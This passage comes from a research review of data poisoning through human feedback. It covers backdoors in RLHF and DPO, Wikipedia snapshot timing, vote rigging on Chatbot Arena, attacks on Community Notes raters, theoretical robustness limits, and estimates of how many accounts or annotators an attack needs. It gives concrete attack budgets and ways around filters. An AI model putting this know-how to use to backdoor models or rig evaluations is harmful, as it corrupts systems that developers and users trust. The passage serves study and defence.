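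The backdoor was much weaker when the researchers used DPO. Scores still rose, but the attack succeeded no more than 30% of the time. The models had learned to prefer the poisoned answer when comparing two answers, but often did not write such answers themselves. Sanderson's team reached much higher success rates in the DPO experiments described earlier, so this result may depend on the tasks and training settings.

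The gains in score are less persuasive than the backdoor results. For MMLU and TweetEval, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with one given no further training. Clean data for the same task would probably have helped just as much, so a developer choosing between the two datasets would have no special reason to take the poisoned one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone would adopt their data. They also ran each combination only once.

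Wan's high-loss filter failed against this attack because the poisoned examples were easier to learn than the clean ones. On two of the three benchmarks, loss separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the poisoned examples had the lower loss. A filter for unusually low loss might therefore have caught nearly all of them, as Wu and colleagues partly recognise, but a developer would have to know whether to filter for high or low loss.

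### Wikipedia edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia logs contributions and relies on volunteers to correct them. The volunteers reverse vandalism within a few minutes on average, but developers usually train models on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. A false edit that is online when the article is copied stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it a minute later.

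*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that Wikipedia's snapshot program copies articles in a fixed, documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. If snapshots are monthly and a false edit lasts five minutes, an edit made at a random time has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of being copied, while a well-timed one is almost certain to be.

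The researchers told Wikipedia about the weakness and proposed two remedies. The program could copy articles in random order, or it could hold back recent edits long enough for trusted moderators to correct them. Holding back edits would make the snapshot slightly out of date, which hardly matters for a model that takes months to train.

### Votes that rank chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models they were. It gives each model a rating, much as a reward model scores answers, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

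chance that A beats B = σ(rating of A − rating of B)

The anonymity is supposed to prevent people from voting for a favourite. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that it offers little protection. Models' wording is recognisable, and a simple program that counted words could identify a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) describes the same problem in rankings of image generators.

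Huang's team then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's records, which contained about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker votes only when the chosen model appears, so most prompts are wasted:

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

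Moving a model from fifth to first would take one person more than 1,700 hours at 30 seconds per prompt, so an attacker would need software or many helpers.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid this waste. Every vote affects all the ratings, because the site calculates them together. If the attacker's model is just below model B, a vote for C over B lowers B's rating and helps the attacker's model overtake it. A vote for C over D can also help, because the attacker's model then gets more credit for its past wins over C. By identifying both models and using every vote this way, Min and colleagues improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one simulation, Phi-3-small rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it only one.

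Such small numbers of votes can matter because models ranked next to each other often have very similar ratings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few well-chosen honest votes can also change the order of the top models.

These results may not apply to the site's main ranking today. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), the site's text ranking now has more than 5 million votes and would probably take more false votes to change, while its code and search rankings have about 100,000 and remain exposed. The paper also considers attackers who choose which models to nominate for the site or which language to write their prompts in. Someone who always wrote in a language that suited one model could help that model while voting honestly.

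### Making false votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the identification program

With no protection, the attacker needs only one account, and the identification program, at about $440, is almost the whole cost. If the site required a login and limited each account to 1,000 prompts, the attacker who needed 206,000 prompts would have to obtain 206 accounts. The site could also ignore votes on previously used prompts. The attacker would then have to prepare the identification program for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for the same attack. A company promoting its own model could avoid most of this expense by recording everything the model wrote and looking for matches.

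Another defence compares each person's votes with how people usually vote. It catches attackers who vote at random when the model they are targeting is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking instead. To catch the second group, the site could publish slightly altered ratings and watch for people whose votes match them. Larger alterations make these attackers easier to detect but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

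Chatbot Arena already used bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it worked with Huang's team to add logins and further tests for bots. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. But Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, report that in October 2024 they sent 100 automated queries to the live site and submitted a vote. In their simulation with 55,000 past votes, an attacker who supplied 10% of the votes could substantially change the ranking.

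### When a vote also becomes training data

A false vote on a leaderboard manipulates a measurement without changing any model. It may mislead customers or investors, but the operator can delete it and recalculate the ranking. It becomes data poisoning only if someone trains a model on the votes.

Developers train on such votes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists Chatbot Arena among the sources of data for tuning models to human preferences. OpenAssistant used its volunteers' rankings to control quality and to train reward models. A false vote used in training works like the poisoned preference labels in the laboratory experiments, and deleting it from the website afterwards does not remove its effect on the model.

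Promoting a model and planting a false claim require different votes. An attacker promoting a model votes for its answers on every subject, whether the answers are good or bad. A reward model trained on those votes might learn to favour that model's style, though Huang's and Min's teams measured only changes in rank. To plant a false claim, an attacker can vote for answers that contain it, whichever model wrote them, and can concentrate on a single subject. A hundred votes of this kind, divided among many models, would barely move the leaderboard, so an operator that looked only for suspicious changes in rank would miss them.

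### Hostile raters in Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is a different case again. Volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and a program learns from the ratings which notes to publish. No language model is involved, but false ratings can still change what the program learns. It tries to favour notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, by assuming that:

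rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Suppose the general average is 0.17, the rater's leniency 0.1, the note's helpfulness 0.45 and its viewpoint 0.4. The program predicts a rating of 0.92 from someone with a viewpoint of 0.5 and 0.52 from someone with an opposing viewpoint of −0.5. It estimates all these values from the ratings and publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. It also ignores raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match its decisions.

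Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. Some raters were hostile and marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the program published none of the helpful notes, even though the hostile raters were not coordinating. The program usually detected and ignored hostile raters when their share was smaller, but above that level they had shifted the consensus so far that their ratings seemed to match it.

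A second group of hostile raters attacked only notes from one side and rated the others honestly. They had a noticeable effect once they made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they blocked every helpful note from that side, while other notes were almost unaffected. If honest raters were also polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, hostile raters could block nine in ten of the targeted notes by making up between 5% and 19% of raters.

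The simulation probably gives a better idea of the program's weak points than of its real error rates. Even with no hostile raters, the simulated program left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished. The simulated raters followed the program's own formula, which represents each person's viewpoint as one number, and real opinions are more complicated. The hostile raters only marked notes down, so the results do not show how many people it would take to get a false note published.

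The percentages can make an attack look harder than it is. Five percent of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data would be nearly 58,000 people. But the average note had only 71 ratings, so 14 people could supply about a fifth of them. Truong and colleagues spread their hostile raters at random and did not test an attack concentrated on one note.

In the simulation, a campaign against one side cut the share of targeted notes that the program published from about 20% to 1%. X could notice such a drop only if it knew which side each note was on, and the program's own estimates were often wrong. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend an independent way to classify the notes.

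## What theory says a minority of contributors can do

A mathematical guarantee covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while an experiment covers only the attacks that researchers tried. Some guarantees show that, under demanding conditions, an operator can get good data even from a crowd in which most workers are dishonest. But these results mostly concern fixed datasets, not systems that keep learning from users.

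### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose five people estimate the price of a used bicycle at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both $100. If the fifth person enters $10,000 instead of $120, the mean rises to $2,076. If they enter $1 million, it rises to about $200,000, and they can push it up without limit. The median stays at $100 in both cases. The fifth person can shift the median only as far as $90, by entering $90 or less, and that is still within the range of the four honest estimates.

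If five people estimate a price and two of them are dishonest, the median stays within the range of the honest estimates. For example, if the honest estimates are $80, $90 and $100, the median will be between $80 and $100, whatever the other two enter. Three dishonest people could set the median to any price.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move a result arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of one fifth for five numbers and one millionth for a million. The median has a breakdown point of three fifths for five numbers, and this approaches one half as the group grows. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question has the same threshold as the median, because it is the median of a list of zeros and ones.

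Most feedback has a fixed scale, which partly protects the mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, one rater in 100 can move the mean by at most 0.04. The median can be easier to move than the mean when honest raters disagree. If two honest raters answer 1 and two answer 5, a fifth rater decides whether the median is 1 or 5. Both results are within the range of honest answers, which here is the whole scale.

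### Honest workers in the minority

An operator who has only the workers' answers cannot get past the 50% limit. Suppose a third of the workers are honest and the rest form two dishonest groups of equal size. Each dishonest group copies the honest workers' pattern of ratings but shuffles which items get which ratings. The operator then has three groups whose members agree among themselves, and cannot tell which group is honest.

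The operator can break the tie by rating a few items personally. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that this is enough even if the dishonest workers collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave. In their set-up, workers rate a large collection of items, and a manager wants to select the best ones. The result uses three quantities:

- α is the share of workers who are reliable.
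- β is the share of items the manager wants to keep, such as the best tenth.
- ε is how far the average quality of the selected items may fall below that of the true best items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the amount of work required is:

ratings per worker: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: 1 / (β × ε²)

Neither figure depends on the size of the crowd. If there are as many workers as items, a project with a million workers needs no more ratings from each of them than one with a thousand. If there are more items than workers, the number of ratings needed from each worker rises in proportion.

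The proof starts from the idea that reliable workers roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group containing a share α of the crowd. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or five if α is 20%. The manager rates a few items personally and keeps the group whose choices best match those ratings.

Finding the groups is hard because two workers in a large project may not have rated any of the same items. The program therefore estimates a complete list of favourite items for every worker at once, while limiting how many different patterns the lists can contain. This limit lets it fill gaps in one worker's ratings from similar workers, but it also lets dishonest workers influence the lists of honest ones. Most of the mathematical work is proving that this influence is small.

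The program also allows each worker the same number of favourites. Without that rule, a spammer could give half the items the highest score and the rest the lowest, and so have more influence than an honest worker who approved of only a tenth of them.

### What the missing constants hide

Halving the share of reliable workers from 50% to 25% reduces α³ from 1/8 to 1/64, so each worker has to provide eight times as many ratings. The number of ratings the manager has to provide hardly changes. Halving ε multiplies the number of ratings by 16 for each worker and by four for the manager.

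Suppose half the workers are reliable, the manager wants the best tenth of the items, and the average quality may fall short by 0.1. If the missing constants were 1, the manager would have to rate about 1,000 items, which is feasible, but each worker would have to rate 800,000, or 6.4 million if only 25% of workers were reliable. By comparison, OpenAssistant's volunteers completed an average of about 46 tasks each.

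The real constants could be much smaller or larger than 1, so these figures can't be used to plan an actual project. Steinhardt and colleagues also think their figure for workers is probably higher than necessary. They hope someone will prove a formula that gives about 700 ratings per worker in this example, instead of 800,000, with the same constants. The manager's figure is close to the minimum when the share of reliable workers is no larger than the share of items to be kept.

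To count as reliable, workers must also make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would. They may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, and may make many mistakes, but this weakens the guarantee. If the manager's judgements are yes or no and each reliable worker matches them only 60% of the time, the permitted shortfall in quality is three times as large as for workers whose ratings match the manager's on average. Making up for this takes 81 times as many ratings from each worker.

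The guarantee also requires the operator to assign items at random. It would not cover a platform where colluders can pick their own tasks.

### Tolerating all but a few workers

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis describe a method that can in principle tolerate up to M − K² adversaries when M workers sort items into K classes. The strict limit is one lower, because the method assumes more than K² honest workers. With 60 workers and three classes, it needs at least ten honest workers and can tolerate 50 adversaries, while a method that requires an honest majority could tolerate only 29.

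The figure comes from the Dawid-Skene model, which describes each worker with nine numbers when there are three classes, one number for each pairing of a true class with an answer. If honest workers make independent mistakes, these numbers and the frequency of each class determine how often any two honest workers agree. The program makes a table of how often each pair of workers agrees. Once the table includes nine sufficiently different honest workers, a tenth honest worker's pattern of agreement is a weighted combination of theirs. Colluders who share wrong answers usually agree with one another in a way that does not fit such a combination, so the program can separate them from the honest workers.

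The program still does not identify which group is honest. The operator can assume that the larger group is, but then the limit on adversaries falls back to half the workers. To tolerate more adversaries, the operator must know at least one worker who is certainly honest, and the program must put that worker in the right group.

The requirement grows quickly with the number of classes. A job with ten possible labels would need more than 100 honest workers. The M − K² figure is also less well established than the result on honest minorities, because Traganitis and Giannakis leave theoretical analysis of the method to future research.

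The new method was tested on a simulated job with 60 workers, three classes and 5,000 items. The adversaries gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the right answer on the rest. As their share increased, the accuracy of ordinary Dawid-Skene soon fell to about 50%. The new method, given one trusted worker, did better than the alternatives for most of the adversary shares tested.

In another test, 30% of the workers were adversaries who made the kinds of mistakes honest workers make on the items they were not attacking. When they attacked only a small share of the items, the program put all the workers in one group and detected none of the adversaries. An attacker who wants to change a few chosen labels would behave this way.

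### Whether attackers can see honest answers

The method assumes that adversaries see the items, and perhaps know the correct labels, but do not see the honest workers' answers. This is reasonable for a contractor who sees only their own tasks, but less so for the OpenAI contractors who review other people's work, or for volunteers on a project that publishes its labels as it goes along.

An attacker who can see honest answers can copy their mistakes too. In a yes-or-no job where honest workers are right 80% of the time, two of them agree on 68% of items if their errors are independent. An attacker who knows where a colleague went wrong can agree with that colleague as often as they like and lie only on the items they want to corrupt, so the agreement table no longer has the structure that the program looks for. Miao's disguised attack on Dawid-Skene used the same knowledge.

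The assumption can fail even if the platform keeps every answer secret. Honest workers often make mistakes on the same difficult items, such as blurred photographs, and an attacker can see which photographs are blurred.

### One rater who exaggerates

Workers who label photographs usually agree that there is a right answer, but people who compare chatbot replies may sincerely want different things, which gives a strategic rater a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much such a rater can gain. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result for themselves by lying.

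They give a simple example with two raters and two qualities, detail and politeness. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on politeness. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B of 0.75, so the program trains the model to give A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike politeness as strongly as they like detail, their reported value for A falls to zero, the total for A falls to 0.5, and B wins with 0.75.

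The program infers how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose, since raters do not normally state it. Someone with a weak preference for polite answers might choose the politer one 55% of the time, while someone who chooses it 99% of the time appears to have a strong preference. A strategic rater can therefore exaggerate this preference by always choosing the politer answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method, which tries to maximise the total value to all raters. In an example similar to the one in their proof, 100 honest raters each value answer A at 0.01, for a total of 1. One strategic rater claims to care greatly about bullet points, which only answer B has, and reports that B is worth slightly more than 1. The method then chooses B, which is worth nothing to the honest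 raters and very little even to the strategic one.

This is a worst case that depends on each honest rater having a weak preference and on the program letting one person report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. If the honest raters each valued A at 0.5, the strategic rater would have to outweigh a total of 50. An operator could cap the strength of any one person's reported preferences. But the proof shows that having many honest raters is not enough protection by itself.

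### What it costs to make honesty the best policy

A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to exaggerate. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters and no further assumptions, any such method can produce a result worth only 1/k of the best possible one.

The proof relies on a theorem about voting by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. If there are at least three possible outcomes, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or rule out all but two of the outcomes. Suppose ten raters each have a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. Always following one rater produces a total value of 1, while the compromise would produce 9.9.

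The researchers' own method is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and, for every feature of an answer, takes the median of the raters' weights. It allows for uncertainty in these estimates by choosing the model that does best in the worst plausible case. A rater's maximum gain from lying shrinks as the raters label more comparisons, and halving it takes about four times as many comparisons from that rater.

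The method avoids the 1/k loss only under the extra assumption that the model can combine features freely. For example, the model must be able to make answers more detailed without making them longer, but real answers often involve trade-offs between such features. Adding raters makes the median a better estimate of the average opinion but increases another part of the possible error. To keep that part constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to label four times as many comparisons.

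A strategyproof method can also be vulnerable to sabotage, because the guarantee only limits what a rater can gain by lying about their preferences, and a saboteur may not be trying to gain anything. Taking the median should still help against a small group of saboteurs, who could not push a feature's weight outside the range of honest estimates. But this requires honest ratings that involve that feature. If a backdoor trigger appears only in the attacker's prompts, there are no honest estimates of its weight to keep the median in range.

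### How many preference pairs an attacker must add

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to make a model adopt a complete set of behaviours the attacker has chosen. They assume the attacker knows the honest data, the starting model and the training method, and can find a pair of answers that differ in any desired way. The models are simplified, with fixed features and adjustable weights.

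For DPO, they give a minimum. If the attacker needs to match the target closely, it is approximately:

3.6 × λ × D² − N

D is the distance between the starting model's weights and the target's, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and N is the number of honest pairs. If λ is 1 and D is 10, the attacker needs at least 360 pairs with no honest data and at least 260 with 100 honest pairs. With 1,000 honest pairs, the formula gives a negative number, which is not a useful minimum.

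Honest data lowers the minimum because the formula has to cover every possible dataset, including one in which the honest pairs already teach the model what the attacker wants and the attacker need not add anything. For a dataset of 42,500 pairs, the size Rando and Tramèr used, the formula gives a positive minimum only if D is more than about 109. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. That comparison depends on the same minimum, so it doesn't conflict with experiments in which attacks on DPO needed fewer false labels.

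They also calculate how many pairs would always be enough, and these numbers grow in proportion to the honest data. One of their formulas for RLHF, applied to single replies, is:

3.6 × (λ × W² + 2 × W × N)

Here W measures the size of the reward weights that lead to the target behaviour, and λ is a penalty on large weights. If W and λ are both 1 and there are 10,000 honest pairs, about 72,000 added pairs would be enough. That is over seven times the honest data, whereas Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by altering 5% of their data.

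The formulas in this research give a number of pairs that is sufficient for an attacker and grows linearly with the original dataset. The true minimum could be far lower, so Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they say an attacker "needs" a number that grows linearly. The formulas don't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples.

The attacks Nika and colleagues construct for RLHF also consist of many copies of a single pair. A duplicate filter would remove almost all of the copies, although an attacker could try to vary the wording.

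Yang and colleagues also give a minimum number of flips for an attacker who can only flip existing labels and will accept a near miss. In the earlier DPO example, an attacker willing to miss the target by 4 needs at least six flips instead of ten. But there may be no set of flips that reaches the target, because the attacker can only relabel pairs already in the dataset.

### Why small attacks can succeed despite these guarantees

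A guarantee about average quality can hold while a targeted attack succeeds. Suppose a manager uses Steinhardt's method to select 10,000 training examples, each either good or bad, with a permitted shortfall (ε) of 0.1. Up to 1,000 could then be bad. Wan and colleagues needed only 100 mislabelled examples to make a model misjudge most negative texts that mentioned James Bond. To guarantee no more than 100 bad examples, the manager would have to reduce ε to 0.01, which would take 10,000 times as many ratings from each worker.

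The measure of success in Nika's research is also poorly suited to backdoors. It compares two models by how differently they answer each prompt, giving more weight to common prompts. On a scale where the greatest possible difference is 2, a model that misbehaves only on a trigger found in one prompt in a million differs from a clean one by at most 0.000002. The two count as almost identical, even though one is dangerous to anybody who encounters the trigger. Planting a backdoor is also easier than replacing all of a model's behaviour, because few honest examples contain the trigger and counteract the poisoned ones.

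Other theorems deal with an attacker who wants the model to get one particular case wrong. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks in which some rule fits all the honest data perfectly. The lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee on the targeted cases is then proportional to d × η, where η is the share of the data that the attacker replaces and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's rules are. A linear classifier with nine features has a VC dimension of 10, so if the attacker replaces 0.5% of its data, d × η is 5%.

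An attacker can do more damage when honest contributors disagree. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which no rule fits all the honest data. The attacker can then add an error of about √(d × η), which is 22% in the same example. Cutting the poisoned share to a quarter of its original size only halves this error. As before, the formula leaves out constants, and here it also leaves out logarithmic factors.

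Even this result holds only if the learner makes some random choices during training. If it makes none, an attacker can force an error rate close to 100% on a chosen target with a small amount of poisoning. These random choices help even if the attacker can see them.

No rule fits preference data perfectly, because honest raters often disagree about which answer is better. Language models are also more flexible than a simple classifier with a VC dimension of 10. If d were one million, the attacker would need to replace only one example in a million for d × η to reach 100%, at which point the formula guarantees nothing. Models with billions of adjustable numbers are even more flexible, so these theorems cannot rule out a successful attack on them, even by a very small group.

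## How many accounts an attacker would need

Most experiments report the size of an attack as a share of the training data or a number of examples. To convert either into accounts, divide the number of poisoned examples the attack requires by the number each account can get into the training set:

accounts = P / (S × A × K)

- P is the number of poisoned examples that must be in the data when training begins. Researchers have measured it mainly for small open models. A provider could measure it for its own model by deliberately poisoning a copy.
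- S is the number of poisoned examples each account submits, which the attacker knows.
- A is the share of those examples that the provider accepts. The provider knows how much it rejects, and a paid worker can partly infer this from refused work.
- K is the share of the attacker's accounts whose data stays in the set until training. The provider knows which accounts it has removed but not how many dishonest ones it has missed.

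Suppose a provider has 42,500 comparisons, about as many as Rando and Tramèr used, and each account gets 200 of them accepted. Poisoning 0.5% of the data takes 213 comparisons, or two accounts. Poisoning 5% takes 2,125, or 11 accounts. In their experiments, poisoning 0.5% made the reward model unreliable when the trigger was present, and poisoning 5% planted a backdoor in the finished language model. If the provider removes half the attacker's accounts before training, the attacker needs three accounts for 0.5% and 22 for 5%.

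A limit of 200 has a precedent in InstructGPT, for which OpenAI allowed at most 200 prompts per user ID (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The cap applied to the customers who wrote prompts, not to the contractors who judged the answers. The last stage of training used about 31,000 customer prompts, so two accounts at the limit could have supplied 1% of them, the smallest share that Chen and colleagues tested in their attack through prompts.

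### How unevenly annotators share the work

Paid annotators often contribute far more than 200 examples each. Four projects from 2021 and 2022 published figures on their workforces:

- OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by searching the web. According to *WebGPT* (2021), five of its 56 contractors provided around half the data.
- Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected the preference dataset that Rando and Tramèr later poisoned. At an early stage, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data.
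- Anthropic also paid people to provoke its models into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.
- OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues' main text does not give their individual shares.

The table shows how many workers it would take to supply 5% of each dataset if every worker in the group contributed the group's average.

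| Project | Group | Average share per worker | Workers needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | Top five | 10% | 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | Top 20 or so | 4% | 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | All 40 or so | 2.5% | 2 |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Top 50 or so | 1.6% | 4 |

One average worker from any of these groups would have supplied more than 0.5% of the data. In the WebGPT project, at least one person must have supplied about 10% or more, twice the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for the whole RLHF process. The 10% figure covers written answers as well as comparisons, so that person's share of the comparisons may have been different. The published average for Anthropic's early data isn't enough to tell whether anyone supplied more than 5%.

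A crowdworker who submitted many poisoned comparisons would also earn money. Anthropic paid its red-team workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets of five an hour. A typical conversation in Bai's dataset produced about four comparisons. At those rates, one worker could supply 2,125 comparisons in about 54 hours and earn roughly $800 to $1,000.

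Anthropic's quality checks at the time might not have caught this person. Bai and colleagues judged the most prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with those who did well. They did not filter workers by how well their choices matched other people's, and later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. They also discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest possible preference. An attacker could keep every comparison in the dataset by always claiming a stronger preference, while honest workers who were unsure had some of theirs thrown out.

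The estimate also depends on the unit of work. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, but OpenAI divided the training loss by the number of comparisons, so both rankings had equal weight. The right unit for that project is therefore the ranked prompt. The training data contained about 33,000 of these, and 5% of them is 1,650.

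These figures are old, and newer ones are scarce. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect such data, found no further information on annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work. Cox reported that some OpenAI projects now include more than 10,000 contractors. If 10,000 contractors did equal work, 500 of them would supply 5% of the data. If the busiest 100 did half the work, ten of those 100 would be enough.

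### A share of the data or a fixed number

The number of accounts also depends on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of false comparisons. Suppose the provider collects ten times as many comparisons, or 425,000. If the attack requires 5% of the data, the attacker now needs 21,250 false comparisons and 107 accounts. If it requires a fixed 2,125, eleven accounts are still enough, although they supply only 0.5% of the data.

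Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a model during pretraining takes a nearly fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models read much more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models.

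Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. Using 250 poisoned documents produced an increase of more than 200 at every model size, but using 100 did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

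Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to learn, and the researchers also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples to succeed at each rate, but it needed more when many of them were in the same training batch, perhaps because the model then had fewer separate steps to learn from.

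Supervised fine-tuning is closer to what paid contributors do, since some of them write example answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got a similar result when they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest.

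The researchers estimate that the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 80% success against Llama, their equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other equations could fit the results about as well. The size of the training steps mattered much more. When they lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's step size to a sixteenth, the number needed rose from 20 to 90.

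### Whether the result applies to feedback

These experiments did not use preference data, and there are reasons to doubt that 250 false comparisons would work as well as 250 documents. A person who plants a document writes the exact text the model will learn to imitate, while a rater usually only chooses between two answers. In RLHF, that choice affects the language model only through the reward model.

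A small backdoor may also disappear in later training. After Souly's team poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the switch to German. Similar training almost eliminated it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The team did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

Rando and Tramèr thought that in RLHF the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the pairs and ran PPO over the prompts twice, the backdoor was weaker than after one pass with 5% poisoned, even though the model met a triggered prompt more often (about 2,550 times, compared with 2,125). However, half of the 2,550 were repeats, which may teach a model less than new prompts do. The total amount of data also stayed the same, so the 5% attack had both a higher share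 and more distinct examples. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same 2,125 false pairs into datasets of different sizes.

Hilel and colleagues varied the number of ordinary votes in their experiments. In their preprint, 1,000 poisoned votes raised the model's acceptance of false financial news from 27% to 85% when there were 2,000 ordinary votes, and from 32% to 73% when there were 10,000. The poisoned share of votes was 33% in the first case and 9% in the second, but the increase in acceptance shrank only from 58 to 41 percentage points. The 73% result is for 1,000 poisoned votes, so the effect of 100 is less certain.

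The ordinary votes were on unrelated subjects, which probably explains much of this. The number of accounts needed therefore seems more likely to stay fixed for planting backdoors or obscure facts than for changing common answers, because a service with more users also collects more honest votes on popular subjects.

### Comparing the channels

The table lists the smallest attacks that had a clear effect in each channel. Few of the researchers searched for the minimum, so smaller attacks might also work. An attacker with fewer powers than those in the studies would probably need a larger attack.

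| Channel and study | Smallest successful budget | Unit | Attacker's powers | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for RLHF, Rando and Tramèr | About 1,275, with two passes of PPO | Pairs | Writes triggers into prompts and chooses labels | Altered an existing dataset; no reviewers |
| Comparisons for DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues | About 210 | Pairs | As above, and sees all the data and has a clean trained model | Few contributors would have this access |
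| Thumbs-up votes, Hilel and colleagues | 100 to 200 | Votes | Writes prompts and votes | Simulated votes; mainly changed multiple-choice answers |
| Example answers, Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 | Examples | Writes prompts and answers | Commercial model, but the researchers supplied all the data |
| Crowdsourced categories, Miao and colleagues | 2, giving 500 labels | Workers | Knows every honest label and how the requester combines them | Simulated workers in a real dataset |
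| Logged conversations, Weeks and colleagues | 240 | Conversations | Writes messages that the chatbot learns to imitate | Simulated users and small chatbots |
| Open instruction datasets, Wan and colleagues | 100 | Examples | Writes texts and labels | No reviewers |
| Search autocomplete, Wang and colleagues | About 100 | Devices | Searches and clicks | Live Google service, but only one phrase |
| Shared malware samples, Batchelder and Jia | Up to 300 | Files | Uploads crafted files anonymously | Real attack on a commercial product |

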